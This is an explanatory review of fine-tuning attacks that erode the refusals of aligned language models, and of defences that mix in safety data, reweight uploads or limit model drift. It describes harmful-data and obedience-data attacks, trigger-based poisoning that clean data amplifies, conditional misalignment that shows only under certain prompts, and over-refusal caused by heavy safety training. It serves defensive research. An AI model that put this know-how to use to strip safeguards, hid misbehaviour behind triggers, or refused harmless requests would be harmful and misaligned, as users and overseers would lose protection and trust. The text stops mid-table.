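# Safety and task performance in defences against fine-tuning attacks on language models

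## Fine-tuning attacks, defences and the two scores used to compare them

A fine-tuning attack further trains a safety-trained language model on wholly or partly harmful data, making it comply with requests it used to refuse. Researchers have proposed many defences, and for most of them they claim that the defended model stays about as useful as an undefended one. Researchers disagree about how far this is true, and the disagreement is largely about how to run and score the experiments.

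In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a vast body of text. This objective does not favour helpful answers over dangerous ones. Alignment is later training that brings the model's behaviour into line with what people want. The two main methods are instruction tuning, in which the model imitates good example answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences between answers supply a reward. An aligned model answers ordinary questions and refuses harmful ones, such as a request for bomb-making instructions. This refusal behaviour is stored in the same parameters as everything else the model has learned, so further training can change it.

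Fine-tuning is that further training, usually on a small dataset for a particular job, such as a company's past support conversations. Each example pairs a prompt $x_i$ with a wanted answer $y_i$, and the training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to make the wanted answers more probable, by minimising

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i).$$

The formula is the same whether the text to fit is the solution to a maths problem or an answer that helps someone commit a crime.

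Adjusting billions of parameters for every customer is expensive, so many services and experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Most of a model's parameters sit in large matrices. LoRA freezes each chosen matrix $W$ and learns only a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA,$$

where $B$ has $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows, and $r$ is small. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million entries; with $r = 8$ the correction has 65,536, or 0.4% as many. According to Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, the company's own service works this way. Google offers both options for open models, and in Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* the advice is that LoRA costs less and needs less data, while full fine-tuning has more potential for quality. For defenders LoRA has a side benefit: the correction $BA$ is a separate object,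 which they can constrain during training or alter afterwards.

### The 2023 result

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration of the problem in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned two aligned models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. To measure the loss of safety, they wrote 330 harmful instructions, thirty for each of eleven categories that the two companies' usage policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 grade every answer from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful).

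Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten explicitly harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20 through OpenAI's paid interface, made it follow nearly any harmful instruction. A second set of ten examples contained nothing explicitly toxic but trained the model to put obedience first. Fine-tuning on this set also removed most refusals from both models, so a provider that relies on screening uploads for toxic content could miss such an attack. The third test involved no attack. Fine-tuning on Alpaca or Dolly, two widely used collections of ordinary instructions and answers, also weakened refusals, though less.

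Qi and colleagues offered two possible explanations for the damage from benign data and did not choose between them. One is catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of new training to overwrite earlier training. The other is a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness, so that training a model towards one pulls it away from the other. If forgetting is the cause, a defender can reinforce the earlier safety training, perhaps with little effort, but if the two aims really conflict, every defence will make the model less helpful.

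Both models are now old and the exact figures are dated, but the effect still appears in newer models. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, ran attacks and defences on newer open models under one protocol and again found that purely benign examples can compromise safety. They also found that an attack's success depends heavily on the model and does not grow steadily with model size. Microsoft currently requires at least ten training examples and tells customers that so few will not noticeably influence the model's responses. That is sensible advice for teaching a model a task, but in the 2023 result ten examples were enough to make a model lose its refusals.

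### Who trains the model, and who can defend it

In a fine-tuning service, the customer supplies the data and the provider trains the model and usually hosts it. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes the version of this setting that most defence papers adopt. The customer controls only the data, and uploads a dataset in which a share $p$ is harmful and the rest is ordinary task data. The provider chooses the training method and its settings, and may filter or modify the upload. It also keeps two datasets of its own, one pairing harmful questions with safe answers and the other pairing harmful questions with harmful answers.

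Huang and colleagues suggest that a customer might upload harmful data to frame the provider, by drawing harmful answers from a model that runs on the provider's servers. A more straightforward motive is to get a capable model that will help with something malicious. They think it is more common, though, for customers to upload harmful data without checking it.

Once a model's weights are public, anyone can train it without going through a provider, using any data and method, for as long as their hardware allows. The developer can only defend it before release. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) argued in a policy brief on the 2023 work that fine-tuning interfaces bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones. Closed models still differ in that the provider can inspect the fine-tuning data and test the finished model.

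An honest developer can also make a model less safe by accident. In this case $p = 0$ and there is no adversary. Qi and colleagues gave the example of a tutoring chatbot for high-school students, whose developer trusts the model's original alignment and doesn't notice that fine-tuning has eroded it. This situation is the easiest to defend, because the developer wants the defence to work and will willingly apply it, and it is probably the most frequent.

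Defences against fine-tuning attacks can act before, during or after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, a defender can harden the aligned model so that later harmful training has less effect. During fine-tuning, a defender can filter the data, mix in safety examples, or limit how much the parameters change. After fine-tuning, a defender can repair the model, for instance by removing the part of the parameter change that caused the harm.

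| Situation | Before fine-tuning | During fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer of a fine-tuning service | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Attacker with an open-weight model | Original developer, before release | Nobody | Nobody |
| Honest developer training an open-weight model | Original developer, before release | The honest developer | The honest developer |

The stages also differ in how much work they require of the provider. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), whose defence *Antibody* combines hardening before fine-tuning with a modified training method, point out that a provider needs to harden a model only once to serve every customer. But this protection is fixed in advance and may fail against longer or more aggressive training than its designers expected. Repair after fine-tuning lets the provider respond to what the training actually did, but the provider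 must repeat it for each customer.

Huang and colleagues give two reasons why providers usually don't rerun the whole of alignment after every fine-tuning job: it costs too much to repeat for each request, and it may damage performance on the task the customer paid for. In cross-phase tests, Li and colleagues found that defences confined to one phase rarely generalised to attacks from another. Their definition of an attack also includes hidden backdoors and tampered add-on components.

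### Fine-tuning services in late 2026

OpenAI, whose interface featured in the 2023 experiment, is phasing out self-serve fine-tuning. It stopped organisations new to fine-tuning from creating jobs on 7 May 2026, and extended the restriction on 2 July to those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will no longer be able to create jobs from 6 January 2027. Models they have already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models.

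Other providers still offer fine-tuning. The worked examples in Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* use Gemini 3.5 Flash. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists Amazon's Nova models, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and several of Meta's Llama models. Amazon has also extended managed fine-tuning on its SageMaker platform to 12 more open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, according to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026). The start-up Thinking Machines Lab made its Tinker service generally available in December 2025, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines makes its Tinker AI fine-tuning service generally available* (2025). Microsoft also runs a fine-tuning service, but it has set 14 October 2026 as the retirement date for the GPT-4.1 family,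 which customers had been able to tune.

These services differ from the usual research setting in two ways. Many of the models they offer are open-weight, so an attacker whom the provider turns away can download the same model and train it elsewhere. For those models, defences inside the service mostly protect honest customers and the provider's own servers. They do more against attackers when the model is closed, as Gemini is. Customers also have more control over training than in the usual threat model. Google Cloud lets them set the number of passes through the data, the size of the LoRA-style adapter and a multiplier on the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters), and Microsoft exposes similar settings. In 2023, customers using OpenAI's interface could choose only the number of passes. Testing a defence only at the provider's preferred settings therefore means testing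 it against a weaker attacker than some real services allow.

### The standard experiment

Most comparisons of defences follow one pattern. Researchers take a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters, often Llama2-7B or Llama3-8B, and make sure it is aligned. They choose a task with checkable answers, commonly SST2 (labelling the sentiment of sentences from film reviews as positive or negative) or GSM8K (school mathematics word problems). They replace a share of the task data with harmful questions and compliant answers, often from BeaverTails, a public dataset of safe and harmful answers to harmful questions. Then they fine-tune the model on the mixture, once with the defence and once without, and test both resulting models for safety and task performance.

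The harmful score is the percentage of answers to harmful test prompts that a judge marks as harmful:

$$HS = 100 \times \frac{\text{answers marked harmful}}{\text{harmful test prompts}}.$$

A lower score means a safer model. The judge may be a moderation classifier, a language model or a keyword rule, and the score can depend on the choice of judge. Fine-tuning accuracy, $FA$, is the percentage of test examples from the customer's task that the model answers correctly. It does not measure general capability or over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

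Huang and colleagues describe a run of this kind with no special defence. They aligned the version of Llama2-7B without safety training on 1,000 BeaverTails examples, then fine-tuned it with LoRA on 1,000 SST2 examples mixed with varying shares of harmful data. The harmful score rose with the share of harmful data, and the aligned model resisted only slightly better than one that had never been aligned. Accuracy on SST2 hardly changed, so a customer or provider who tracked only accuracy would not have noticed the problem.

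Training on SST2 with no harmful data also barely changed the harmful score, which seems at odds with the 2023 finding about benign data. The difference is probably due to the task, since SST2 trains a model only to output a label, whereas Alpaca trains it to comply with all sorts of open-ended instructions. If so, we can learn little from experiments on SST2 about the problem honest developers face.

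The starting model also varies. Many groups begin with Llama2-7B-chat, which Meta aligned at length, while Huang's group usually does the alignment itself so that it can track how the model forgets. Alignment on a thousand examples is much less thorough than Meta's, and the two kinds of starting model may fail in different ways. Careful researchers use separate harmful examples for the attack, the defence and the test, but when all three sets come from BeaverTails, the defender has in effect already seen the style of the attack.

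Both scores also respond to the amount of training. Nguyen and colleagues held the harmful share of a GSM8K dataset at 20% and varied its size: with more examples the model became better at mathematics and more harmful. A method that simply trained less would score well on safety and badly on the task, and the limiting case is a provider that accepts the upload and changes nothing. So neither score means much by itself. What a defence achieves is its difference from the undefended baseline, the same model put through the same fine-tuning with no defence:

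$$\Delta HS = HS_{\text{defended}} - HS_{\text{undefended}}, \qquad \Delta FA = FA_{\text{defended}} - FA_{\text{undefended}}.$$

There is a trade-off when a defence lowers both the harmful score and accuracy. In an invented example, an undefended model has a harmful score of 60 and an accuracy of 90, and a defended one has 15 and 88. The defence lowers the harmful score by 45 points and accuracy by 2. If accuracy stays level or rises while the harmful score falls, the experiment shows no trade-off on these two measures. The comparison also depends on how the undefended baseline is trained. Huang and colleagues picked a small learning rate partly because it kept fine-tuning from raising the harmful score much. A real provider might well do the same, but the baseline then already has some protection, which leaves less for a defence to improve.

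Researchers draw three conclusions from such differences. Some hold that a defence can provide safety with little or no loss of task performance. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, report that their defence resists harmful fine-tuning while improving performance on the customer's task. Others hold that safety and task performance inevitably conflict, because some of the changes that make a model more useful to a customer also weaken its refusals, so a defence that blocks those changes must also limit the model's usefulness. Still others think the published measurements are not yet enough to settle the question. Huang and colleagues surveyed the field and declined to say which type of defence works better against which type of attack, since many papers test only some of the attacks and papers use different data even for the same type of attack.

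## The case for mixing safety examples into the training data

The simplest way to preserve a model's refusals during fine-tuning is to keep training it to refuse. The provider adds some harmful questions with safe answers to the customer's data and otherwise trains as usual. A few hundred examples can make a large difference, and the model often does the customer's task about as well as it would have without them. These results are some of the best evidence for the view that safety can be preserved with little loss of task performance.

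### The mixed loss

Suppose the customer uploads $N$ examples and the provider adds $M$ safety examples, and let $L_{\text{task}}$ and $L_{\text{safe}}$ be the average losses on the two sets. Training on the pooled data minimises

$$L_{\text{mix}}(\theta) = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \alpha\,L_{\text{safe}}(\theta), \qquad \alpha = \frac{M}{N+M}.$$

The proportion of safety data therefore acts as a weight, $\alpha$, which a provider can also set directly by counting each safety example more or less than once. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives ordinary fine-tuning, and when $\alpha$ is near 1 the model trains almost entirely on refusals. Each update follows a weighted average of the task and safety gradients, and $\alpha$ matters most where the two point in opposite directions.

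A small $\alpha$ should be enough to preserve refusals with little loss of task performance. An aligned model already gives its refusals high probability, so its loss on the safety examples starts near zero, and so does their gradient. The safety term therefore hardly affects training until fine-tuning begins to erode the refusals. Then the loss on the safety examples rises and their gradient pushes the parameters back. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Lisa*, measured this loss after ordinary fine-tuning and found that it rises with the share of harmful examples in the fine-tuning data.

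The numbers are less favourable in an attack, because $L_{\text{task}}$ then includes the harmful examples. If 10% of a 5,000-example upload is harmful and the provider adds safety examples equal to 3% of the upload, the 500 harmful examples outnumber the 150 safety examples by more than three to one.

### A few hundred examples

The figure of 3% comes from *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), by Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues. They trained three base models, LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B, to follow instructions using 20,000 Alpaca examples and between 100 and 2,000 added safety examples. For the safety examples, they took questions from a public collection of attempts to provoke harmful answers. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to rewrite the questions as instructions and write safe answers, most of them refusals.

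Without safety examples in its training data, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe answers to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. Adding even 100 safety examples made its answers less harmful, and adding 500 to 1,000 made them substantially less harmful. With all 2,000 safety examples, general capability hardly changed. Accuracy went from 77.16% to 77.09% on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and from 79.65% to 79.33% on PIQA (everyday physical reasoning). On AlpacaEval, where ChatGPT compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, the win rate went from 30% to 33%, which is within the noise.

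The drawback was over-refusal. Bianchi and colleagues also tested their models on 50 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" The model trained with 2,000 safety examples was needlessly cautious on more than half of them. This problem had not shown up on any of the capability benchmarks.

This experiment involved no attack. The models had no earlier alignment to lose and the training data contained no deliberately harmful examples, so it showed that a small amount of safety data can teach refusals, not that it can preserve them while other examples train the model to comply. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) tests plain mixing under attack. The task was AGNews (sorting news articles by topic), the harmful share was 10%, and the defender added 500 safe examples to the training data for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Mixing did little harm to accuracy, which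 was 90.8%, but it protected the model poorly: the harmful scores on three safety tests were 16, 46 and 85.

### Alternating between datasets, and hiding a prefix

Lisa, short for "lazy safety alignment", trains the model for $K_1$ steps on safety data, then for $K_2$ steps on the customer's data, and repeats the cycle. Alternation alone helps only a little when the provider spends few steps on safety. On SST2 with a harmful share of 10%, Huang and colleagues measured a harmful score of 51.6 with no defence, 46.0 when they split each 1,000-step cycle equally, and 48.4 when they spent only 100 of those steps on safety data. They traced the weakness to drift: during each long stretch on the customer's data, the parameters moved far from where the safety steps had left them.

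So Lisa adds a penalty on that movement. Let $f$ be the loss on the safety data, $h$ the loss on the customer's data, and $w_t$ the parameters at the start of cycle $t$. Each cycle solves, approximately,

$$\tilde{w}_{t+1} = \arg\min_w\; f(w) + \tfrac{\rho}{2}\lVert w - w_t\rVert^2,$$

$$w_{t+1} = \arg\min_w\; h(w) + \tfrac{\rho}{2}\lVert w - \tilde{w}_{t+1}\rVert^2.$$

The penalty weight $\rho$ controls how strongly each stretch of training keeps the model near where the previous stretch ended. At $\rho = 0$, Lisa only alternates between safety and task data. A very large $\rho$ barely lets the model change, so it keeps its refusals but doesn't learn the task. Raising $\rho$ from 0 to 10 on SST2 lowered the harmful score from 49.0 to 36.3 and accuracy from 95.4% to 94.5%. The safety data is still necessary, since average accuracy fell to 87% with the penalty alone.

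Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment*, adapted the backdoor attack for defence. In a backdoor attack, an attacker puts a trigger, such as an odd phrase, into some training examples so that the model later misbehaves whenever the trigger appears. In their defence, BackdoorAlign, the trigger produces refusals instead. The provider puts a secret string of 150 random tokens in front of each safety example and leaves the customer's examples unchanged, so the model learns to associate the string with safe answers. Once the model is in use, the provider silently adds the string to every request.

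BackdoorAlign tested the defence by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and no ordinary task data, and scored the answers with a keyword rule. The harmful score was 94.9 with no defence, 34.9 with 11 ordinary safety examples and 3.6 with the same 11 behind the secret prefix, compared with 3.3 for the original model. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the scores for the same three conditions were 75.6, 60.0 and 14.9. General capability stayed close to the undefended model's. But the protection depends on the provider running the model. Without the prefix, the defended Llama model's harmful score rose to 26.2, so customers who could download the weights and run the model themselves would lose most of the protection the prefix adds to plain mixing.

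Both groups also tested uploads in which about a tenth of the data was harmful examples and the rest came from a real task. In the table, "plain" means mixing in safety data with no further change. The task score is accuracy for SST2 and GSM8K, and word overlap with a reference answer for the other two tasks.

| Defence, model and task | Harmful score: none / plain / defence | Task score: none / plain / defence |
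|---|---|---|
| Lisa, Llama2-7B, SST2 | 51.6 / 43.9 / 40.2 | 95.0 / 95.2 / 94.8 |
| Lisa, Llama2-7B, GSM8K | 52.3 / 48.9 / 36.8 | 22.1 / 21.5 / 17.9 |
| Lisa, Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 46.9 / 46.1 / 36.7 | 24.3 / 22.8 / 28.0 |
| BackdoorAlign, Llama-2-7B-Chat, dialogue summaries | 72.0 / 22.6 / 10.6 | 48 / 47 / 46 |
| BackdoorAlign, Llama-2-7B-Chat, database queries | 55.6 / 14.6 / 6.9 | 95 / 92 / 91 |

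The two groups used different judges, so the harmful scores are comparable only within a row. The model's harmful score was 34.6 after fine-tuning on clean SST2 data. Measured against that baseline, Lisa prevented about two-thirds of the damage on SST2 and lowered accuracy by only a tenth of a point. On mathematics, Llama2-7B lost almost a fifth of its accuracy, whereas Mistral-7B became more accurate. BackdoorAlign removed most of the harm and lowered accuracy by two to four points.

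Other groups have measured larger losses in task performance. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to write database queries. BackdoorAlign lowered the harmful score from 15.4 to 6.9 and the task score from 99.4 to 91.5; Lisa lowered them to 12.0 and 94.3. Both methods also lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by one to three points. In the AGNews experiment in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Lisa cut the three harmful scores to 1, 4 and 14, but its accuracy was 79.4%, compared with 87.8% for the paper's own method, which constrains selected tokens during training. Both papers propose rival defences, so their researchers had less reason to tune Lisa carefully. The amount of training may matter too. When Huang and colleagues cut the SST2 upload from 5,000 examples to 1,000, Lisa's loss in task performance grew from 0.1 to 3.8 points,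 probably because the drift penalty slows learning and a short run ends before the model can catch up.

### Choosing and reweighting examples

If safety examples work mainly by correcting refusals that are weakening, an example the model already handles well contributes little. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) selected safety examples on this basis. For each candidate, they compared the model's internal representations of the safe reference answer and of its own answer, and kept the examples where the two differed most in refusal. They then added safety examples amounting to 1% of the data while fine-tuning Llama3-8B-Instruct on seven ordinary tasks. The average harmful score was 59.2 with randomly chosen examples and 13.7 with selected ones. When plain mixing fails at a given dose, the choice of examples may therefore be a bigger cause than the dose.

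A provider can also select from the customer's data. SEAL, by Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), gives every uploaded example $z_i$ a weight $v_i$ and looks for weights such that a model trained on the weighted upload also fits a trusted safe dataset. With $\ell_i$ for the loss on $z_i$ and $L_{\text{safe}}$ for the average loss on the safe dataset, the problem is

$$\min_v\; L_{\text{safe}}(\theta_v), \qquad \text{where } \theta_v \text{ minimises } \sum_i v_i\,\ell_i(\theta).$$

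Solving this exactly would mean retraining the model for every change in the example weights, so SEAL updates the model and the example weights together. The model trains on both datasets, and an uploaded example's weight falls if the model fits it badly. The provider then discards the lowest-weighted examples, typically a fifth of the upload, and fine-tunes as usual on the rest.

Shen and colleagues tested SEAL on 90,000 ordinary instructions mixed with 22,000 potentially unsafe ones. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of a model fine-tuned on all the data, so a win rate of 50% means no difference. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SEAL won 69.3% of comparisons on harmful prompts and 53.9% on the customer's task. Bianchi-style mixing won 64.5% and 54.2%, and the two methods combined won 77.3% and 53.9%. Safety and task performance rose together, as one would expect if the unsafe examples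 were also poor examples of the task. Selection helped less when the whole upload was benign. SEAL discarded a tenth of the data and won 52.6% of comparisons on harmful prompts and 49.8% on the task.

Some of SEAL's benefit comes from training on less data. On another model, Merlinite-7B, keeping a random 20% of the uploaded data improved safety by 15.2 points, slightly more than keeping the 20% that SEAL ranked highest. But SEAL's selection improved task performance more, by 3.3 to 4.7 points compared with 2.9 for the random selection.

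*Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* (2026) adds a harmful reference set to the safe one. The method treats the weighted upload as a distribution $P(w)$ and uses optimal transport, which measures the least total cost of turning one distribution into another. Here the cost of matching two examples is the distance between the aligned model's representations of them. The weights solve

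$$\min_w\; (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{OT}(P(w), Q) - \lambda\,\mathrm{OT}(P(w), H),$$

where $Q$ is a set of 50 trusted examples of the customer's task and $H$ is a set of 5,000 harmful examples. The first term pulls the weighted data towards $Q$, the second pushes it away from $H$, and $\lambda$ balances the two. The provider keeps the 80% of examples with the highest weights and trains more strongly on those near the top.

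On AGNews with 10% harmful data, the method reduced the harmfulness of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 0.291 to 0.054, on a scale from 0 to 1, while accuracy fell from 87.6% to 85.9%. Bianchi-style mixing reduced harmfulness only to 0.256, with 87.2% accuracy. On GSM8K, the method reduced harmfulness from 0.403 to 0.074 and raised helpfulness from 3.95 to 4.11 out of 5. With the newer Qwen3-8B on AGNews, it reduced harmfulness from 0.626 to 0.239 while accuracy fell by one point, and Bianchi-style mixing had no benefit. SEAL did poorly in these tests. On general instructions, it reduced Llama's harmfulness from 0.426 to 0.361, about the same as random selection (0.360).

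### Compute, over-refusal and mismatched data

The simpler methods add little work. Lisa took 8% longer than ordinary fine-tuning and used about 3 GB more memory. BackdoorAlign needs a handful of examples and adds 150 tokens to every request. SEAL requires more, since training its selector took 14 to 20 hours, compared with 16 hours for ordinary fine-tuning on the full dataset. Shen and colleagues note that a provider can reuse the selector's ranking whenever it trains on the same data, but a fine-tuning service receives new data with every job.

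Over-refusal is harder to dismiss, because it increases as more safety examples are added, while the safety benefit levels off. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports both trends in a study of how to choose safety examples. Over-refusal probably occurs because the model learns to associate refusal with surface features of harmful prompts, which harmless prompts can share (*Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, 2026).

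Adding the right kind of harmless data reduces over-refusal. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a small Portuguese model whose developers added harmful prompts to its safety training without adding general data. General data fell from about 49% of the mix to 10.6%, and over-refusal nearly doubled. Restoring the proportion fixed most of the problem. Harmless prompts that look like attacks also help, according to *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026). An 8-billion-parameter model trained only on difficult harmful prompts refused 74–84% of these harmless prompts. When the training data included an equal number of them with helpful answers, the refusal rate dropped to 30–51%, while the success rate of attacks rose by only three to five percentage points. That is a good trade-off, though a model that refuses a third of these harmless requests would still irritate users.

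Safety examples can also fail because they differ from the prompts the model will face or from the data it is being fine-tuned on. Bianchi and colleagues found that safety examples phrased as questions ("How do I...?") protected less well against instructions ("Write a guide to..."). For BackdoorAlign, Wang and colleagues picked one safety example from each of the 11 harm categories in their test. When they used examples generated by a language model instead, the harmful score rose from 3.6 to 20.7. The push-pull method was even more sensitive, and replacing its 50 trusted task examples with general safe data from BeaverTails brought harmfulness to 0.543, worse than the undefended baseline of 0.426. To keep the loss in task performance as small as reported for these methods, a provider therefore has to know something about both the customer's task and the likely misuse.

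### When clean data strengthens an attack

Two studies from 2026 show that diluting harmful data with clean data can hide a problem or even create one, although the mixed loss suggests that adding clean data should at worst have no effect. Both studies concern broader misbehaviour than lost refusals, and their clean data consists of ordinary helpful answers.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. Training on insecure code alone can make a model give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. After training on the mixture, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to standard test questions were misaligned. When a system prompt asked for answers in a code template resembling the insecure training data, 22.3% were misaligned.

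Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which poisoned data had little effect until they added clean data. They instructed a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, had it continue number sequences for a user called Michael, and fine-tuned the original model on 5,000 of these sequences. The sequences contained no German, and the fine-tuned model never answered in German. After they added 100,000 ordinary sequences for other users, the model answered in German on 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others. Training longer on the poisoned examples alone did not produce this effect.

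They explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data the task (continuing sequences) and the trigger (Michael) always occur together, and training attributes the trait mostly to the task. Clean examples of the same task without the trait rule out that attribution and leave the trigger. With $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples, the fraction of the trait that appears in conversation when the trigger is present is

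$$T = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)},$$

where $q$ runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for closely matched data, and $a$ and $c$ are constants. With their illustrative values, $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples give $T \approx 0.03$ alone and $T \approx 0.76$ with 100,000 matched clean examples.

A harmful version of the experiment had a similar but weaker result. The poisoned examples showed a model gaming its grading criteria under a system prompt that requested this. Under that prompt, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time when trained on these examples alone, and 15.7% of the time when clean answers to similar tasks made up 80% of the data. The rate was 9.7% with Alpaca as the clean data and 6.0% with GSM8K. Under a normal system prompt, the model looked no worse than before fine-tuning.

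Clarke and colleagues used small models and poisoned data they had made themselves, and the effect needs a trigger that the clean data lacks. It therefore does not apply to attacks that use plainly harmful examples and no trigger, which are what most of the defences above face. But it does mean that a provider cannot judge part of an upload harmless by training on that part alone, or assume that more clean data makes a suspicious upload safer. If every harmful example in an upload shares a feature that the refusals in the provider's safety examples lack, the contrast might even help the model link that feature to compliance. None of these studies tested this, but BackdoorAlign may benefit from the same contrast in reverse, since Wang and colleagues suggest that harmful examples without the secret prefix strengthen the link between the prefix and refusal. Clarke and colleagues propose removing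 or standardising templates and tags that identify a source before mixing data, but they have not yet tested this precaution.

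## The case for limiting how far fine-tuning moves the model

Mixing in safety examples changes what the model learns from. A provider can also limit how much the model changes, whatever the data contains. The aligned model refuses harmful requests, so a fine-tuned model that stays close enough to it should refuse them too. Most defences of this kind add a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\, D(\theta, \theta_0).$$

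Here $\theta_0$ is the parameters of the aligned model, $D$ measures how far the model has moved from it, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Lisa's drift term is similar, since it penalises movement in the parameters after each switch of dataset.

These defences need little or no safety data, and the provider doesn't have to predict what harmful data will look like. But a penalty on moving the model also limits the changes the customer is paying for. It can preserve safety with little loss of task performance only if harmful changes are large and useful changes are small on the chosen measure of distance. The defences differ mainly in which measure they use.

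### Outputs and internal features

One option is to compare the two models' predictions. The usual measure is the KL divergence between two probability distributions $p$ and $q$ over the next token $v$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero when the distributions $p$ and $q$ are identical, and large when $p$ gives high probability to tokens that $q$ gives almost none. Developers have long used it in reinforcement learning from human feedback to stop a model from drifting. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) applies it to fine-tuning on a customer's examples. With LoRA, computing the divergence needs no second copy of the model, because switching off the correction $BA$ recovers the original.

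Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, compared internal representations instead. Two sets of parameters can be far apart and still compute nearly the same thing, so they suspected that distance between parameters was a poor guide to what a model had forgotten. Their penalty, LDIFS, uses

$$D(\theta,\theta_0) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \Phi_\theta(x_i) - \Phi_{\theta_0}(x_i) \rVert_2^2,$$

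where $\Phi_\theta(x_i)$ joins the model's internal activations for example $x_i$, taken from several layers, into one vector.

The LDIFS experiments used image models and measured forgetting, not safety. After ordinary fine-tuning on satellite photographs, a model scored 98.9% on that task, but its accuracy on eight other image tasks fell by an average of 3.8 points. With LDIFS, it scored 98.2%, and average accuracy on the other tasks rose by 1.3 points. A penalty on parameter distance also gave 98.2%, but average accuracy on the other tasks fell by 0.9 points. If refusals behaved like these other abilities, a provider could preserve them while losing less than a point of accuracy on the fine-tuning task.

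### The first few tokens

A uniform penalty restricts the model more than necessary if refusal depends on only a small part of each answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that it does, because alignment mostly changes how a model begins its answers. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96.1% of its answers to harmful test prompts with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they made the unaligned base model begin its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", its harmfulness score fell from 68.6 to 2.1.

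Fine-tuning attacks undo alignment in the same place, the opening tokens. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples changed the model's predictions most there, and six updates raised the harmful score from 1.5 to 87.9.

Harmless data can have a similar effect. An aligned model assigns very high probability to openings such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while task data usually starts with the answer. This mismatch produces large early updates at the opening tokens, which may disrupt refusals. When a model was fine-tuned on database queries, its harmful score reached 13.6 after ten updates and was only slightly higher after more than 600. This is a more specific version of the forgetting explanation from 2023. It is also more hopeful for defenders, because it implies that the damage has little to do with the task.

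Their defence therefore restrains the opening tokens much more than the rest. With $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, the loss on an example is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t} \log \sigma\!\left( \beta_t \log \frac{p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_{\theta_0}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} \right).$$

The gradient at each token is the ordinary one multiplied by a weight,

$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\!\left( \beta_t \log \frac{p_{\theta_0}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} \right).$$

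The weight starts at 1 and falls towards 0 as training makes the token more probable than it was under the aligned model, and it falls faster when $\beta_t$ is larger. Once a token has become ten times as probable, the weight is 0.02 if $\beta_t = 2$ and 0.89 if $\beta_t = 0.1$. Qi and colleagues used 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for all later ones. They also raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten updates, a common precaution called warm-up, because every weight is 1 at the start and the loss does not yet limit how far the model moves.

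The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat under ordinary fine-tuning, ordinary fine-tuning with warm-up, and the full defence. The task score is accuracy for mathematics and, for the other two tasks, word overlap with a reference answer.

| Fine-tuning data | Harmful score: ordinary / warm-up / defence | Task score: ordinary / warm-up / defence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9 / 89.4 / 4.6 | none |
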